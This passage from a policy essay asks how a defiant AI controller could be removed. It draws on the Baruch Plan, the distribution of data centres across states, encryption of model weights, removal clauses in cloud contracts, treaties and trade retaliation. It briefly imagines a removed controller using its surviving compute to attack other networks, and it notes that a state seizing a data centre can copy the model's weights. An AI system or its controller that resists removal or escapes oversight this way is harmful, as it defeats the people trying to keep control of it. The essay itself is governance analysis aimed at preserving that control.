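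*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* accepted that the Authority could never defend a plant against the country around it. A United Nations guard would be "little more than a token". The founding charter would instead spread plants and stockpiles across several countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would have similar ones on theirs. A seizure would also be an unmistakable warning. That country would need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect a war, and the Authority would keep stocks of bomb material small so that it could not go faster.

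The plan deliberately left out punishment to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented it to the United Nations that June, made punishment central. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), listed seizing a plant among the offences and demanded penalties "as immediate and certain in their execution as possible". Under his proposal, no country could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. Baruch thought a country could build a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, and perhaps sooner if it had prepared in secret.

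Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons first and discussing controls afterwards. He also rejected any limit on the veto. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could still block them with its veto in the Security Council.

A softer line on the veto probably wouldn't have saved the plan. Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb, and Gromyko later wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The Americans wouldn't surrender their bombs until controls were working. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* had told them that if the plan collapsed during the transition, their existing plants would still be in the United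 States, leaving them in "a favorable position", which Moscow had no reason to find reassuring.

### Would the same idea work for data centres?

Like atomic plants, data centres are large, visible and impossible to defend against their host country. They are badly distributed for this purpose, because about 72 per cent of AI computing power is in the United States. This could be corrected without moving any chips. If the stock kept growing at its latest rate of 2.6-fold a year and every new chip went elsewhere, the American share would fall to about 28 per cent in a year. But the United States would have to stop adding chips for that year, and a country that is ahead is as unlikely to accept such a limit now as it was in 1946.

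Suppose the invented controller's 100 units were nevertheless spread evenly over five states, and that it gave up after losing more than 50. Removing it would then take any three of the hosts, and so would protecting it. This works like a three-of-five threshold signature, with buildings and police instead of keys. No state could remove or save the controller alone, whereas in the original example state A could do both. But if removal required stopping every copy of the model, each of the five hosts would have a veto.

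The comparison is weakest on time. A country that seized an atomic plant still had to make the bombs, whereas one that seizes a working data centre may be able to use the model the same day. Weights are also easier to copy than plutonium. Spreading a controller over five states puts a copy within reach of each government, and if the data centres in four of them are cut off, the fifth still has enough compute to run thousands more copies.

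Encryption might stop a host that seized the weights from running copies on other machines. Petrie and colleagues describe weights that only approved chips can decrypt. The host would still have the approved chips in its building, so those chips would also need licences that expire.

Even a perfect division of sites would serve a more limited purpose than removal. Dividing sites was meant to stop one country from gaining an advantage over the rest, and it might do that for AI if all five hosts could run the same model. But if the removed controller were using its 20 surviving units to attack other people's networks, equally good models elsewhere would only help defend those networks.

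Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, draws a different lesson from nuclear history. Belfield proposes that an international agency check how each country regulates AI, and that countries that fail the check be unable to import advanced chips. Belfield argues that AI chip suppliers are in a stronger position than nuclear suppliers because many steps in making AI chips have only one to three companies, while each type of nuclear dual-use good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide.

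If the agency counted protecting a defiant controller as a failure, state B would risk its future chip supply by protecting one. But state B would keep the chips it already had, and the threat would have little effect on a state that controls the suppliers. Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies run a joint project to train the most advanced models. This could give the allies a formal say in who controls the project, though it would do nothing for countries outside it. Export controls and national AI safety institutes already exist, but Belfield expects the full set of institutions to take years or decades to establish.

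### Contracts

Cloud providers could promise to act on a removal. Banks already make a similar promise when a company borrows against its bank account. In a "control agreement", the bank promises to follow the lender's instructions about the account without asking the borrower for further consent.

A cloud contract could name the body whose removal decisions count and the digital key that body uses to sign them. The provider would check the signature but not judge whether the decision was right. It would have to cut the controller's network access within, say, an hour and then give the account to the successor. The contract would protect the provider from legal claims for obeying, and the controller couldn't change the clause without the body's agreement. Cloud X would no longer have to work out which of two rival groups was its customer.

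The controller has to accept this clause before any dispute arises, and few would do so voluntarily. Belfield suggests that governments should let companies accumulate many chips only if they comply with safety rules, and a removal clause could be one of the conditions. Investors could also demand the clause before investing.

Cloud X might break the promise anyway. In the earlier example, it expected to lose $10 billion on its shares if the controller was removed, so $1 billion in damages wouldn't deter it. Many courts also refuse to enforce agreed damages far above the real loss. The clause would therefore be most useful as grounds for a quick court order forcing Cloud X to act. Big developers' contracts are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether any already includes such a clause.

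### Treaties, court orders and publicity

A contract doesn't bind the government of state A, which could forbid Cloud X to carry it out. A treaty could bind that government, and it would work best if the voting body could take its decision to a judge without needing a minister's approval each time.

Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in more than 170 countries enforce commercial arbitration awards made abroad, and can refuse only for a few reasons, such as an unfair hearing or a conflict with public policy. A treaty on removing AI controllers could work the same way. A judge in state A would check that the vote had followed the rules and then order both cloud providers to act. No state has signed such a treaty, and a hostile court could stretch the public-policy exception to cover almost any important developer.

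It would be weaker still if the defiant controller were a government. In 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay about 50 billion dollars to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. Russia refused, and the shareholders have been trying to seize its property through foreign courts ever since.

Tying the switch to a legitimate decision also requires a national law that forbids officials to order a cut-off without a judge's approval. Such a law might have prevented the June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models, which rested on a letter from one department. Requiring a judge's approval need not cause a long delay. In August 2024 a Brazilian Supreme Court judge ordered internet providers to block the social network X, which had refused to name a legal representative in the country. A panel of judges upheld the order three days later. Starlink, the satellite provider controlled by X's owner,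 Elon Musk, at first refused to block X but complied the next day. X returned in October after paying its fines and naming a representative.

The Brazilian case also shows the limits of judicial approval, since critics objected that a single judge had too much power over what people could read. A removal law could require a panel of judges from the start. They would have to consider the case in secret, then give the controller a hearing within days of the cut-off.

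A duty to publish would make misuse easier to spot. State A would have to publish every cut-off order, with its reasons, as soon as the machines were off. It should also have to publish every request it refused. Any request it hadn't answered within two days should count as refused, so that State A couldn't hide a veto behind an endless review. Governments that keep such orders secret, as the Commerce Department did with its first letter to Anthropic, are unlikely to accept this duty voluntarily.

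### Who punishes a host state that breaks its promise?

All these legal ties fail if state A signs the treaty, passes the law and then protects the controller anyway. Someone with leverage over state A would then have to punish it, and if that someone is another state, it can break its promise too.

Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles* objected to Baruch's punishments during the 1946 negotiations, arguing that a nation immoral enough to commit a major violation would probably also refuse its punishment. According to a newspaper report reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, the UN commission's version of the plan added that a grave violation might give other countries a right of self-defence. The last resort was therefore war. A world body with an overwhelming army could force any country to accept punishment, but nobody could then compel that body.

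States sometimes keep their promises even when no higher authority can force them to. In 2003 the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled that American steel tariffs broke its rules. The WTO can only allow the injured countries to retaliate. The European Union prepared tariffs on more than two billion dollars' worth of American goods, and President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs that December.

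This worked because the European Union was big enough to hurt the United States and was willing to do it. Ecuador won the right to retaliate against the European Union over bananas in 2000 but never used it, since tariffs on European goods would have hurt Ecuador more. The system also depended on American cooperation. The United States blocked the appointment of new appeal judges until, in December 2019, too few remained to hear cases. Since then a losing country has been able to avoid a final ruling by filing an appeal that can't be heard.

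An AI controller would be worth much more to its host than steel tariffs. The FlexHEG companion paper has a simple model of when two rival blocs would keep an agreement on AI. Keeping it is worth 1 to each bloc, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Let *W* be the value of winning, *D* the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *q* the chance that whoever breaks the agreement first wins if there is no catastrophe. Neither bloc gains by breaking it as long as

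*W* × (1 − *D*) × *q* < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, the agreement holds as long as *q* is below about 74 per cent. The paper describes these assumptions as reasonable but notes that the result is sensitive to the value of winning. If winning is worth 3, *q* has to be below 37 per cent. Two evenly matched blocs would each have a 50 per cent chance of winning an open race, so at that value either would break the agreement even without a head start.

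The model is about arms control, but a host that protects a defiant controller is making a similar bet. The removal agreement is easier to enforce in one respect, because a host that refuses to carry out a removal has to do so openly and the others can respond at once. A bloc that trains a forbidden AI model in secret may gain months before anyone notices.

They would mostly respond by withholding chips and trade. That could well be enough against state B, which has 15 units and imports its hardware. State A is a much harder case, because losing new chips would take months to weaken it, and in the meantime it could retaliate by withholding parts, software or military protection. The coalition would have to stay together throughout. South Africa faced no punishment for letting Omar al-Bashir leave, and its partners had far less to lose by punishing it than the coalition would by punishing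 state A.

Dividing the levers among several parties can therefore replace a final enforcer only where the host state needs the other parties more than it needs the controller. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* recommends an internationally agreed Off Switch, but even the chips, keys and buildings it would act on would still be on some state's territory.
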